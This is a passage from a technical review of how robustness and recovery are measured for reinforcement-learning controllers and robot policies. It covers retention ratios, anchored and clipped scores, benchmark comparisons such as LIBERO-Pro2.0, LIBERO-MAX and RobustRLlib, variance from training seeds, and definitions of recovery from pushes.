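| Area under the curve, divided by the severity range | Sum of (width of each step × mean return at its two ends) / (highest severity − lowest) | 612.5 | 425 |
| Severity-weighted area | Sum of s × P(s) / sum of s | 425 | 370 |
| Severity at which the return falls below 400 | Straight line between levels, as for the survival threshold | 3.2 | 2.7 |

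A does better on four of the measures, while B does better on raw drop and retention. B also has the higher return at level 4, the most severe. The two curves cross at a severity of about 3.4.

Normalising the area can also reverse the ranking. Some benchmarks divide the area by the controller's nominal return, which gives an average retention ratio that includes the nominal point. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tampers with the camera images of simulated robots, uses a clean-normalised area of this kind. B scores higher on this measure, with 0.85 to A's 0.68.

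The choice of weights can change which controller scores higher on the weighted area. Weights proportional to severity leave A ahead, but weights proportional to the cube of severity put B ahead, by 335 to 310. Heavier weights on severe levels suit a tester who cares mostly about rare, violent disturbances. If the four levels make up 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of disturbances in service records, those shares are the natural weights, and the result is the expected return when a disturbance occurs. A then leads by 698 to 451.

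A threshold likewise depends on the return the task requires. If the task requires 400, A tolerates more severe disturbances than B. If 300 is enough, A fails at level 3.6, while B still meets the requirement at level 4, where the sweep ends, so B's threshold is censored.

### What retention rewards

Retention is measured relative to the controller's own nominal score, so a controller that performs poorly without disturbance can still have high retention. One that scored 50 at every disturbance level would have perfect retention but be nearly useless.

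Something close to this happened in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which tested controllers while altering their commands in four ways. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a standard controller had a nominal return of 9,745. Controllers that had trained against an adversary had a nominal return of 1,461. Averaging the ratios over the four disturbances gives 0.66 for the standard controller and 0.81 for the adversarially trained ones. Yet the adversarially trained controllers earned less than a quarter of the standard controller's return under every disturbance. (The paper prints the better of two adversarial training methods in each column, so the 0.81 may not belong to any single controller.)

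Retention is more useful for studying one controller under several disturbances, where the denominator stays the same. Chen and colleagues use it this way for a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity they tested, but only 0.33 under the strongest blurring of its camera images. A tester choosing between controllers needs their scores under disturbance on a common scale.

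A simple way to credit nominal performance is to add the nominal score to the mean score under attack, as Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) do in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* to pick the most robust method for each video game in their tests. By that rule, A gets 1,425 and B gets 900. The rule gives nominal performance as much weight as all the disturbed conditions together, which a reader may or may not agree with.

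Retention also hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 scenes nominally and in 72 of the same 100 when disturbed, for a retention of 0.90. It may have lost 8 successes and gained none, or lost 20 and gained 12. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests robot policies on 8,000 pairs of undisturbed and changed scenes, therefore reports retention together with the difference in percentage points and the share of nominal successes that turn into failures. That share would be 10% in the first case and 25% in the second. The benchmark also keeps scenes that end before the planned change in the total, so a policy cannot improve its score by failing early.

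### Moving the zero point

Suppose the task's designer now subtracts one point for every step of a 400-step episode. Every return falls by 400, so the gap between A and B stays the same at every level, but the retention ratios change substantially.

| After subtracting 400 | 0 (nominal) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 500 | 400 | 250 | 50 | −200 | 0.25 |
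| Controller B | 100 | 80 | 40 | −20 | −100 | 0 |

B's retention of 0.80 becomes a score of 0, and A's 0.58 becomes 0.25, so A now ranks higher. The subtraction doesn't change either controller's drop in return, but it removes four fifths of B's nominal return and less than half of A's, so B's drop is now a much larger fraction of its denominator.

A retention ratio therefore needs a meaningful zero. Zero survival or zero successes is the worst possible result, but where zero falls on a scale of returns often depends on arbitrary choices in the reward's design. If a disturbance turns a positive return negative, the ratio is negative too and can't be read as the share of performance retained. In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, one player in the tests by Nie and colleagues won every point undisturbed and lost every point under attack, so its retention was −1. In the 2025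 study of altered commands, a simulated four-legged robot's return fell from 2,964 to −114, a retention of −0.04.

Subtracting a floor from both parts of the ratio solves this problem:

floor-corrected retention = (P(s) − L) / (P(0) − L)

When every return falls by 400, the floor falls by 400 too, so the ratios go back to their original values. Anchored scores are also unaffected, provided that both anchors shift with the returns. With the floor corrected, a controller with a weak nominal score still has an advantage, and B's mean is again 0.80.

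### Averaging ratios across tasks

A different problem arises when researchers divide each controller's score by a reference controller's score and then average the results over several tasks. Suppose controller X scores 2 on one task and 1 on another, while controller Y scores 1 and 2.

| Reference | X's ratios | X's mean | Y's ratios | Y's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
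| X | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 |

X appears 25% better when Y is the reference, and Y appears 25% better when X is, although their results are mirror images and neither should rank higher. Scoring double the reference raises the ratio from 1 to 2, but scoring half lowers it only to 0.5, so a controller that does both appears better than the reference. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this a critical flaw because changing the reference can reorder the methods arbitrarily. They trace the point to a 1986 paper by Fleming and Wallace.

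The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, gives 1 for both controllers with either reference. Jordan and colleagues note that it does not fix the other problems with ratios. Ratios still depend on where the scale starts, so a task with scores between 0 and 1 produces much larger differences than one with scores between 1000 and 1001. The geometric mean is also zero if any ratio is zero and is not meaningful for negative ratios, and both zero and negative ratios are common under severe disturbance.

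Their own solution replaces each score with a percentile, the share of runs by a pool of reference algorithms that did no better on that task. They designed it for comparing training algorithms, but it would also suit returns measured under disturbance. Subtracting 400 from every return, or stretching the scale in any way that keeps the order, leaves the percentiles unchanged. The drawback is that the score depends on which algorithms are in the pool.

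### Anchors and clipping

On a single task, any fixed pair of anchors ranks the controllers in the same order. When scores are averaged over tasks, the distance between a task's anchors affects how much that task counts. If the two tasks above have ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 4, X averages 62.5 and Y averages 50, and swapping the ranges swaps these averages. Anchored scores therefore still depend partly on the choice of reference, but the anchors stay the same when a new controller joins the comparison, and anyone can check them if they are published.

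The meaning of a score of 100 also varies between tasks. Chen and colleagues give the source of each anchor they use. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the lower anchor is the published return of random actions (−20.27) and the upper is that of an expert policy (3,234.3). On a car-racing task, the upper anchor is 900, the return at which the task counts as solved. In one maze, it is the most goals the moving point could physically reach in the time, and for a humanoid robot, it is the undisturbed return of one particular trained controller. A score of 80 can therefore mean 80% of the way to an expert's return or to a physical limit, depending on the task.

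Nie and colleagues plot their video game results twice, with random play as the lower anchor in both plots. The first plot uses a human player's score as the upper anchor, which suits claims about how well a method plays. The second uses nominal performance, which suits claims about how little a method loses. In the second plot, their method loses less than 1.7% under an attack that can change each pixel by up to 5 of its 255 brightness steps, while the best earlier method loses about 18%.

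Anchored scores can fall outside the range of 0 to 100, and some researchers clip them to fit. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports an undisturbed score of 121.2 for its own method and 114.7 for a competing one, on one set of training data for a simulated walking robot. Clipping would turn both into 100. It would also hide the start of a decline, since a controller could fall from 121 to 100 under disturbance with no change in its clipped score.

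Clipping scores before averaging them can reverse a ranking. A controller with scores of 120 and 60 averages 90 and ranks above one with 85 and 85. If the tester first clips scores at 100, the first controller's average drops to 80 and the steadier controller ranks higher. Chen and colleagues leave their scores unclipped. Clipping can be justified if performance beyond the upper anchor has no practical value, but then the anchor has to mark the point where further improvement stops being useful.

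A retention ratio above 1 may be due to chance. In one of the games tested by Nie and colleagues, a method scored 7.12 undisturbed and 7.34 under the strongest attack, a retention of 1.03. Each score had a standard error of about 0.15, so sampling error alone could easily produce this gain.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of grid

A test condition cannot distinguish two controllers if both always succeed or both always fail. Banuş and colleagues' learned controller survived every episode with pushes of up to 2.0 metres per second, in every direction. Those pushes fill 24 of the grid's 60 cells and contribute 40 of the controller's 77.29 points. Its survival rate averaged 62% in the other 36 cells, which would have been its grid score if the sweep had started at 2.5 metres per second. The mild pushes still help distinguish it from the conventional controller, whose threshold for pushes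 to the right was only 1.96 metres per second. But when two versions of the learned controller both survive all the mild pushes, the difference between their grid scores is only 60% of their average difference in the remaining cells.

If one trained controller completes 100 episodes in a cell without a fall, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 3%.

A test that nearly every controller fails is as uninformative as one that nearly every controller passes. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), which tests language models on tasks such as online shopping, found that every method can collapse when the disturbance is extreme enough. When the researchers stored the models' weights with only 4 bits each, success rates on the shopping task fell below 10%, and they consider differences between methods less informative at that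 level. Retention makes such differences look large, because success rates of 2% and 4% differ by a factor of two even though they may be only a handful of episodes apart.

Adding magnitudes that no controller survives lowers every score. If Banuş and colleagues had added ten of these to their grid, both grid scores would have halved, and the gap between them would have shrunk from 27 points to 13. Stopping the grid at 2.0 metres per second would have given the learned controller 100%. The choice of directions also affects the score. Pushes straight up and down make up a third of it, although a walking robot is more likely to be pushed from the side.

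The spacing of the disturbance levels determines how much each one counts. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library for testing controllers under attack, includes an example with disturbance sizes of 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. A plain average weights each level at 25%. The area under the curve weights them at 10%, 25%, 40% and 25%, because each point's weight depends on the gaps beside it. The area is less sensitive to how a tester spaces the levels, but it still depends on where the range ends.

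Severity labels can hide the same choices. Chen and colleagues group their conditions into four levels, and the fourth means different things on different tasks. Motor strength at that level is 0.6 or 1.4 times normal on the hopper but 0.05 times normal in one of the mazes. The comparison between gravity and blur above has the same weakness, since there is no basis for treating the largest change in gravity as equivalent to the strongest blur. For the battery-inserting robot, however, the researchers also marked values measured on the real machine, a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both are at the second level, so readers can tell which part of the curve describes ordinary operation and which describes worse conditions.

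### One score or the whole curve

A single score is sometimes the only practical option. Chen and colleagues ran 20 algorithms through 220 disturbed conditions, which produced too many results to compare by eye. An engineer who has to choose one controller, or decide whether a new version is worse than the last, needs a rule that gives one answer. Averaging also reduces noise, as the small spread in the grid score showed. Fixing the formula before the test stops researchers from searching the curves afterwards for a summary that favours their method. The case for a single score is strongest when the weights come from real operating conditions, because the score then estimates the performance a user will experience.

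The argument for reporting the full curve is that averaging can hide differences that matter. When Banuş and colleagues retrained their controller without the ability to adjust foot placement, the grid score fell from 77.43% to 66.60%. The thresholds fell by 1.19 metres per second for pushes to the left and 0.93 for pushes to the right, but rose by 0.31 for downward pushes. Fixing the stepping rhythm lowered the grid score by only 1.12 points but lowered the threshold for upward pushes by 0.62 metres per second.

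Controllers can also specialise in one severity. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers against attacks of a constant size and found that each was robust mainly at that size, with little benefit against much weaker or stronger attacks. A test at one severity would therefore favour a controller trained at that severity, while an average over severities would penalise a specialised controller without showing where it does well.

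Publishing the full curves with the score takes little extra work. Banuş and colleagues plot every directional curve beside the grid score, and Zhang and colleagues report undisturbed performance and the full curves along with their normalised area. Readers who prefer other weights, anchors or thresholds can then recalculate the score from the values at each severity level. The score alone is not enough to recover the curves or to tell whether two controllers change rank at the severities that matter for a particular machine.

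## Comparative experiments in simulation

Researchers can use scores and curves to compare training methods when they test several controllers under the same disturbances. Since 2022 these comparisons have grown from four methods on one task to twenty methods on nine tasks. The largest finds a modest advantage for methods designed to be robust.

### Early comparisons

Glossop and colleagues used their simulated cart and pole to compare two standard training methods, PPO and SAC, with two robust ones, RARL and RAP. The robust methods train a controller against an adversary, a second learned program that applies forces to destabilize it. The researchers raised each test disturbance from a level that most controllers could handle to one at which they all failed, and averaged 25 episodes at each level. The robust methods did about as well as the standard ones. PPO kept nearly its full score when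 the test added a constant force of up to 5 newtons to its commands.

Training with noise rarely helped either. The researchers retrained PPO and RAP with random noise, but the versions trained without it did best in almost every test, even when the test was noisy. Doubling PPO's training to 2 million steps did not change this. The results cover only one simple plant. The score was also the return divided by the number of steps the episode lasted, so a controller that dropped the pole early was not penalized for the steps it missed.

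Gu and colleagues extended this kind of test to more than sixty tasks, from walking robots to teams of controllers. Their software, Robust-Gymnasium, can disturb observations, commands or the plant, either at every step or once per episode. Existing algorithms often fell short on the harder tasks even with a single disturbance. According to Chen and colleagues, however, the benchmark evaluated only four robust algorithms and did not cover delays.

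### Twenty algorithms and 220 disturbances

Chen and colleagues published their own library, RobustRLlib, in October 2026. It contains 23 training algorithms, of which 6 are standard, 15 are robust and 2 combine robustness with safety limits. There are 273 disturbance settings: 220 for the main comparison, 44 that test one entry point at a time, and 9 for the experiments on combined disturbances.

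The main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms. Eight are online, which means they learn by acting in the simulator, and twelve are offline, which means they learn from a fixed set of recordings. Each group is tested in 110 settings across six tasks, three of which are common to both groups. Most settings change gravity, body shape or motor strength. The researchers trained every algorithm five times from different random seeds, froze the resulting controllers and ran each one for 20 episodes per setting. The episodes are paired, so every controller starts from the same conditions. The total is 220,000 disturbed episodes.

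The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones on the anchored scale at the mildest of four severity levels, and 5.1 points higher at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as severity rose.

Part of this lead arises because a robust method usually modifies a standard algorithm, its base, and some bases are better than others. The researchers therefore also compared each method with its own base, where they had one.

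| Type of robust method | Lead over the average of all six standard algorithms | Lead over its own base (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the controller learns | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, disturbs the simulator in training | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes how the controller learns | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, alters the recorded data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
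| Offline, generates possible futures from a learned model | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The lead averages about 8 points across methods in the first comparison and about 4 in the second. The second better shows what robust training adds, because four of the six standard algorithms are offline, so the first mostly compares online methods with algorithms that learned from recordings, partly on other tasks. The second comparison omits four methods that have no matched base, and two of its rows are each based on a single method.

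Even the comparison with the base method is not always equal. ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train against an adversary that falsifies the sensor readings, had about 5 million training steps, while their base, PPO, had 2 million. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which PPO lacks. PPO used one learning rate on every task, while the ATLA methods had settings chosen for each task. Chen and colleagues point out that the original ATLA study gave its methods the same extra training. The comparison is therefore faithful to the earlier one, but it doesn't show how PPO would perform with 5 million steps, a memory and settings chosen for each task.

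### Declared targets and combined disturbances

Most robust methods are designed for one kind of disturbance, such as false sensor readings or changed physics. The researchers ran 22 settings on the one-legged hopper, once with the online algorithms and once with the offline ones, to test whether the disturbance a method is designed for predicts its strengths. Among the online methods, DR-SAC, which varies the physics during training, was best under both changed physics and delays, while ATLA-SA was best under disturbed observations and commands. The best offline algorithm depended on where the disturbance entered the system.

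Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's target does not determine where it performs best. The evidence is narrow because nearly all of it comes from the hopper. Both leading online methods also won on their own targets, and in the main comparison, the families that target changed physics did best when the physics changed. A declared target therefore seems to be a fair guide to one of a method's strengths, but it doesn't rule out others.

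The combined tests used only two algorithms, ATLA-SA and the offline method RORL, on two tasks. For the hopper, the researchers varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the body with a force of 119 newtons, added noise to the motors and delayed commands by one or two steps in the same episode. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they combined changed physics with sensor noise, an irregular control rate and a goal moved by 25 centimetres. Both algorithms fell below half their nominal scores and did worse than under any single disturbance.

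Combined disturbances should lower the score more than either does alone, so a better test compares the combined score with the one predicted from the separate results. Delay alone reduced the hopper's score by about two thirds. If another disturbance alone halved the score, and the two acted independently, about a sixth of the original score would remain. A combined score of a fifth of the original would then be lower than either separate score but higher than predicted.

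### A drawer and its joint limits

In the drawer test mentioned earlier, a controller must pull a cabinet drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. Chen and colleagues ran it under 14 conditions, each with one quantity outside the range used in training, such as a cabinet with 1.4 times its normal mass or commands that arrived 67 milliseconds late. The two controllers that did equally well each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes.

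The simulator also penalizes straining the joints against their limits, with a penalty budget of 20 per episode. The controller trained with SPiDR-PPO stayed within this budget in 84% of episodes, while the one trained with DR-PPO never did.

This is weak evidence that robust training protects the joints. SPiDR-PPO trains the controller to stay within a budget of 20, the same budget that the test uses. DR-PPO varies the physics but has no such limit in its objective, so its training did not reward sparing the joints. Testing a standard controller trained with the budget but without varied physics would show how much of the 84% is due to robust training. The comparison is fairer in training length, since both methods had the same number of steps, but it includes only three training runs per method.

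On a humanoid walking task in the same study, the two controllers with the highest returns stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

### Robot policies that use images and instructions

Many newer robot policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cream cheese on the bowl", and output arm movements. They are expensive to train, so researchers usually test published models as they are. LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is a common test, and many models now succeed in more than 90% of its undisturbed episodes.

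*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 22 changes made before an episode starts and 20 made during one, such as moving the target, blocking the path or repeating an old command. The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks. They also checked 1,648 altered scenes in six rounds, watching more than 82 hours of video to confirm that each task still made sense and was physically possible.

Undisturbed success ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%, and changes during the run lowered it by 26.5 points on average. The policies mostly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between undisturbed success and success with changes during the run, though Fast-WAM fell from second place to fifth and π0.5 rose from seventh to third. For changes made before the start, the correlation with undisturbed success was 0.77. The disturbed test is most useful for comparing the best policies. Five of them scored between 97.1%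 and 98.5% undisturbed, too close to separate, but between 64.6% and 81.8% with changes during the run.

One experiment suggests why the policies fail. The researchers put an obstacle in the robot's path and gave the policy either live images or only the last image from before the obstacle appeared. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9% of episodes with live images and 50% with frozen ones. The obstacle therefore did not physically prevent success in at least half of the episodes, and the changed images seem to have caused many of the failures.

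*LIBERO-MAX* isolates the effect of a change more precisely. Its 8,000 cases cover eight kinds of change, with 1,000 cases each. For each case, the researchers first run the policy without a change. They then restore the starting state, replay exactly the same actions up to a set moment, make one change and let the policy continue. The success rates of the 14 policies tested fell by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points, and the policies failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the cases they had solved without the change. Moving the target reduced success the most for 11 of the policies, while changing the lighting usually had little effect.

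Seven policies appear in both benchmarks.

| Policy | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, undisturbed | With changes during the run | *LIBERO-MAX*, no added change | With one change during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 76.9% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 79.7% | 65.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 72.2% | 77.4% | 59.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 42.0% | 24.0% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 66.0% | 62.6% | 37.7% |
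| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 43.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4% | 63.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% |

The top three keep their order, but Fast-WAM drops from fourth to last. Its score without an added change also differs, from 97.8% in one benchmark to 42.0% in the other. This is because *LIBERO-MAX* takes its scenes from two earlier robustness benchmarks, so many already have unusual lighting, viewpoints or objects. The reference condition in *LIBERO-MAX* therefore isn't nominal in the usual sense, and retention ratios from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

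The effect of a change also depends on when it happens. *LIBERO-MAX* applied the same camera shift before the start or during the run. X-VLA's success fell from 68.2% to 1.3% when the camera moved before the start, and to 12.4% when it moved during the run, after the robot had already approached the object using the familiar view. A test that changes scenes only before the start can therefore overstate the harm from a camera that slips during operation. It can also understate other kinds of harm. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the container was in a new place from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the run. This comparison is less exact because the two changes may differ in size.

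Settings outside the trained network can also change the results. X-VLA predicts several movements from each set of images. On a subset of 800 cases, its success under change rose from 10.8% to 39.2% when it carried out 16 movements instead of 2 before using new images. This difference is larger than the gaps between most of the policies in the table.

### Whether the disturbance took place

A change planned for the middle of a run happens only if the run gets that far. In *LIBERO-MAX*, the change occurs when the gripper first comes close to a chosen object, so a policy that never approaches the object isn't tested on the change. The benchmark therefore reports trigger coverage, the share of cases in which the change occurred. Coverage ranged from 87.7% for SmolVLA, the weakest policy, to 96.6% for MolmoAct2.

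Coverage affects the comparison because a case without the change repeats the first run and adds nothing to the measured loss. Dividing the loss by coverage gives the loss among cases where the change took place. This raises SmolVLA's loss from 11.0 to 12.5 points and MolmoAct2's from 13.4 to 13.9, so SmolVLA's apparent advantage shrinks by more than two fifths.

The main results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* do not include trigger coverage, and one of its combined tests shows why it would help. Five policies succeeded in 15% to 21% of episodes when an object blocked the container where the robot should put something down, and in 63% to 93% when the robot's joints were displaced. With both changes together, they succeeded in 60% to 81%. Displacing the joints is unlikely to help a robot deal with a blocked container. More probably, the displacement altered the run so that the blocking object didn't appear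 or no longer stood in the way.

Another combination in the same benchmark produced suspiciously low success rates. The policies succeeded 70% to 88% of the time when the fit and position of an opening changed, and 87% to 99% of the time when an object was recoloured. With both changes, all five policies succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations. But with eight tasks, a policy that always succeeds at one and never at the other seven scores 12.5%. All five policies scored close to that despite being built differently, so the combination may have made seven of the tasks impossible. The human review doesn't rule this out, because its 335 evaluation scenes equal 8 tasks times 42 single changes, minus one pairing that does not apply, leaving no scenes for combinations.

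### Overlap between training and testing

A robust score can mean that a controller copes with new disturbances or only that it was trained on the ones in the test. Chen and colleagues trained DR-SAC on the three walking and running tasks with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The mildest test level on those tasks uses 0.9 and 1.1, so at least 18 of the 110 online settings lie at the edge of its training range. The harshest level uses 0.6 and 1.4, well outside that range. This overlap can explain only a little of the robust methods' larger lead at the mildest level, because DR-SAC is one of 14 robust methods, but it matters more when comparing DR-SAC with one other method.

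For the humanoid, the researchers state where each of the 29 disturbed conditions lies relative to a common reference range, so readers can judge the 5 beyond it separately. Of the others, 6 are inside the range and 18 are on its boundary. Not every method trained across the range. Standard PPO trained only under normal conditions, so even the disturbed conditions inside the range were new to it.

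Training and test disturbances can also overlap in kind rather than size. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes further training of π0.5 on a mix of 800 demonstrations with five kinds of change and 800 ordinary ones. On tasks left out of this training, success under the same five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the path it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a moved camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The policy clearly learned something that carried over to other tasks. Four other policies scored between 28.0% and 46.7%, but none of them had this extra training, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is more robust.

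Training on one benchmark's disturbances may not improve performance on another's. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on LIBERO-Plus, a collection of altered LIBERO scenes. On a later benchmark, it averaged 59.2% under changes made before the task started, compared with 59.3% for a version trained only on the original LIBERO tasks.

### Training runs and episodes

Two controllers trained in the same way from different random seeds can behave quite differently under disturbance. A comparison of training methods therefore has two sources of chance, the training runs and the test episodes. With R training runs and E episodes for each,

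(standard error)² = (variance between runs) / R + (variance between episodes) / (R × E)

Running more episodes reduces only the second term. Suppose a method's controllers succeed in 70% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. That spread is plausible, since Banuş and colleagues found a standard deviation of 14.7 points in their worst cell.

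| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 10.0 |

The first and third rows both use 100 episodes in total, but the third has a smaller error because it spreads them over 20 training runs. The first row has the numbers of runs and episodes that Chen and colleagues used for each setting. Averaging over many settings makes the chance variation between episodes very small, but the same five controllers appear in every setting of a task, so the variation between training runs remains. The researchers allow for this by resampling whole training runs to calculate their intervals. With only five runs, this method makes the intervals about a tenth too narrow, which is not enough to change which intervals in their comparison exclude zero. The intervals also treat the tasks as fixed, so they don't show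 how well the methods would work on new tasks.

The last row of the table corresponds to testing one published model on as many cases as *LIBERO-MAX* has. The standard error from the episodes alone is about 0.5 points, which is the right figure for someone who plans to use that model. For a claim about how the model was trained or designed, the error in this example is 20 times larger. *LIBERO-MAX* leaves differences between training runs out of its intervals and does not claim to isolate the effect of a policy's architecture.

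### One simulator's physics

Running more seeds and episodes cannot correct an error in the simulator, because every run of every controller contains the same error. Varying the friction coefficient, for instance, does not test whether the simulator's formula for friction is right. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass, friction or stiffness. It imitates a dropped object by placing the object at a new spot without simulating the fall, so it tests whether a policy can find and pick up the object again, but not whether the policy can prevent the drop.

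In both LIBERO benchmarks, moving the target does far more harm than changing the light. Because the two benchmarks build on the same simulated tasks, this is weaker evidence than the same result from two unrelated simulators. Chen and colleagues use more than one simulator, but for different tasks, so their work does not show whether their rankings depend on the physics engine. Running the same controllers on the same task in a second simulator would test this, although a ranking that holds in both can still change on a real machine.

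## Recovery experiments and how recovery is measured

Recovery experiments measure whether a machine returns to what it was doing after a shove and how long the return takes. The comparisons so far do not show this, because they mostly measure how much of its task a controller completes under disturbance. The quadruped study with the 60 pushes, for example, measured only survival.

### Push, tolerance, hold and deadline

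The tester lets the machine run normally, pushes or displaces it at a set time, and then measures the gap between what it does and what it should do. A run counts as a recovery if the gap shrinks to within a tolerance before a deadline and stays there for a required time, called the hold. The recovery rate is the share of disturbed runs that recover. The recovery time is the time from the disturbance to the start of that hold.

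*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states each of these choices. Its controller makes a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, imitate recorded human movements on uneven ground. Each run lasts 10 seconds. From 2.0 to 2.2 seconds, a horizontal force of 50, 100, 150 or 200 newtons acts on the pelvis while the recorded movement continues. The robot is within tolerance when its heading is less than 30° off and its horizontal velocity is off by at most 0.5 metres per second. To count as recovered, it must be within tolerance no later than 5 seconds after the push ends and stay there until the run ends.

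The robot must therefore be within tolerance throughout the last 2.8 seconds. The researchers also report results for a 3-second deadline, which requires a longer hold, throughout the last 4.8 seconds. In one set of tests, their controller's recovery rate was 57.0% with the 3-second deadline and 69.5% with the 5-second one. Some of the extra 12.5 percentage points are slow recoveries. Others may be quick recoveries with a brief lapse later, such as a robot that was back on course at 3 seconds, drifted off at 6 and returned at 7.

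The deadline also affects how far apart two controllers appear. When the researchers removed the heading instruction from their controller, its recovery rates were 35.2% at 3 seconds and 45.4% at 5 seconds. Without the velocity instruction, the rates were 37.0% and 52.3%. The gap between the two versions therefore grew from about 2 percentage points to about 7 with the longer deadline.

A tolerance applies only to the quantities included in it. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) pushed the same model of robot sideways in simulation to compare their training method, ADP, with an older one, AMP. The AMP robot regained its commanded velocity, but its body kept rocking by 10° to 15° for almost 2 seconds. The ADP robot was within 3° after 1 to 1.5 seconds. With a tolerance on velocity alone, the AMP robot would count as recovered while still rocking. The tolerance in *P-BFM* has no condition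 on posture, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading their rate as a general measure of recovery from falls.

Some definitions of recovery omit the tolerance. *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) counts a simulated humanoid as recovered if it never tilts beyond 45° and returns to "stable standing" within 10 seconds, but gives no thresholds for standing. On open floor, the success rate fell from 100% at 100 newtons to 68% at 300. With walls nearby, it was 100% at every force, but without those thresholds, readers can't tell whether a robot leaning on a wall would count as standing.

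Other results in the same paper are hard to interpret. It gives success rates of both 85.0% and 93.5% for a 150-newton push with normal physics, a larger difference than chance would usually produce in 200 episodes. The controller succeeded 99% of the time with low friction, delay and extra mass combined, but only 75.5% of the time with extra mass alone. Liu suggests that the controller can identify the new physics more easily when several things change at once.

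Push sizes also differ. All three papers use the Unitree G1, so multiplying force by duration gives a rough comparison. The largest push is 30 newton-seconds in *RecoverFormer* and 40 in *P-BFM*, while the standard push in *ADP* is 99. Yet the success rate in *ADP* is 91.4%, well above the rates in *P-BFM*. The controllers and tasks differ, but so do the criteria for success. *ADP* counts a trial as successful if the robot does not fall.

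### Runs that were off course before the push

A controller's recovery rate can be low because it was already failing to follow the movement before the push. Wang and colleagues compared their controller with an earlier one, PMT, which recovered in only 1.1% of runs. In 99% of its runs, PMT had already left the tolerance at some point in the second before the push, so its low recovery rate reflects trouble following the movements at all. The same happened in 20% of runs with their own controller and in 32% with a third, UFO. The researchers point out that the differences in recovery rate cannot be attributed to the pushes alone.

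Repeating every run without the push would help to separate failures caused by the push from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose 80% of the undisturbed runs stay within tolerance throughout the last 2.8 seconds, compared with 70% of the pushed runs. The push then accounts for about 10 of the 30 percentage points of failure. Discarding runs that were already off course when the push came works less well, because each controller would be tested on a different set of movements, and a poor controller mainly on easy ones.

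Some pushes are too weak to move the robot out of tolerance. *P-BFM* counts these runs as successes, so its success rate combines resistance to a push with recovery from it. That suits a user who cares only about where the robot ends up. A tester who wants to study recovery should also report how many runs went out of tolerance.

### What happens to failed runs

A run that never recovers has no recovery time, so an average recovery time needs a rule for handling such runs. A recovery rate can count them as failures, as *P-BFM* and *RecoverFormer* do.

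Lee and colleagues give every fall a fixed penalty time. They do not state its size, but their averages narrow it down. One controller, trained without reference movements, stayed up in 5.5% of runs and had an average recovery time of 10.52 seconds. If its successful runs took less than the penalty time, the penalty must be between about 10.5 and 11.1 seconds.

ADP cut average recovery time by 48%, from 4.76 seconds with AMP to 2.48, but these averages include the penalties for falls. AMP fell in 26.6% of runs and ADP in 8.6%. In runs without a fall, recovery took an average of about 2.5 to 2.7 seconds with AMP and 1.7 seconds with ADP. ADP therefore took about a third less time to recover when it stayed up, and the rest of the improvement comes from fewer falls. Across the four methods and three reduced versions of ADP in the paper, recovery time and success rate have a correlation of −0.995,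 so the penalised time adds little information beyond the success rate.

In *KungfuAthleteBot*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026) start a humanoid on the ground in various twisted or flat positions and measure the time until its shoulders and body orientation are close to standing and stay so for half a second. They leave failed runs out of the average and count them separately because, they note, time alone can favour controllers that trade stability for speed. Their controller took 0.69 seconds on average, and the fastest of five others took 1.57. The table comparing the six controllers gives only times, so it does not show whether any of them traded stability for speed.

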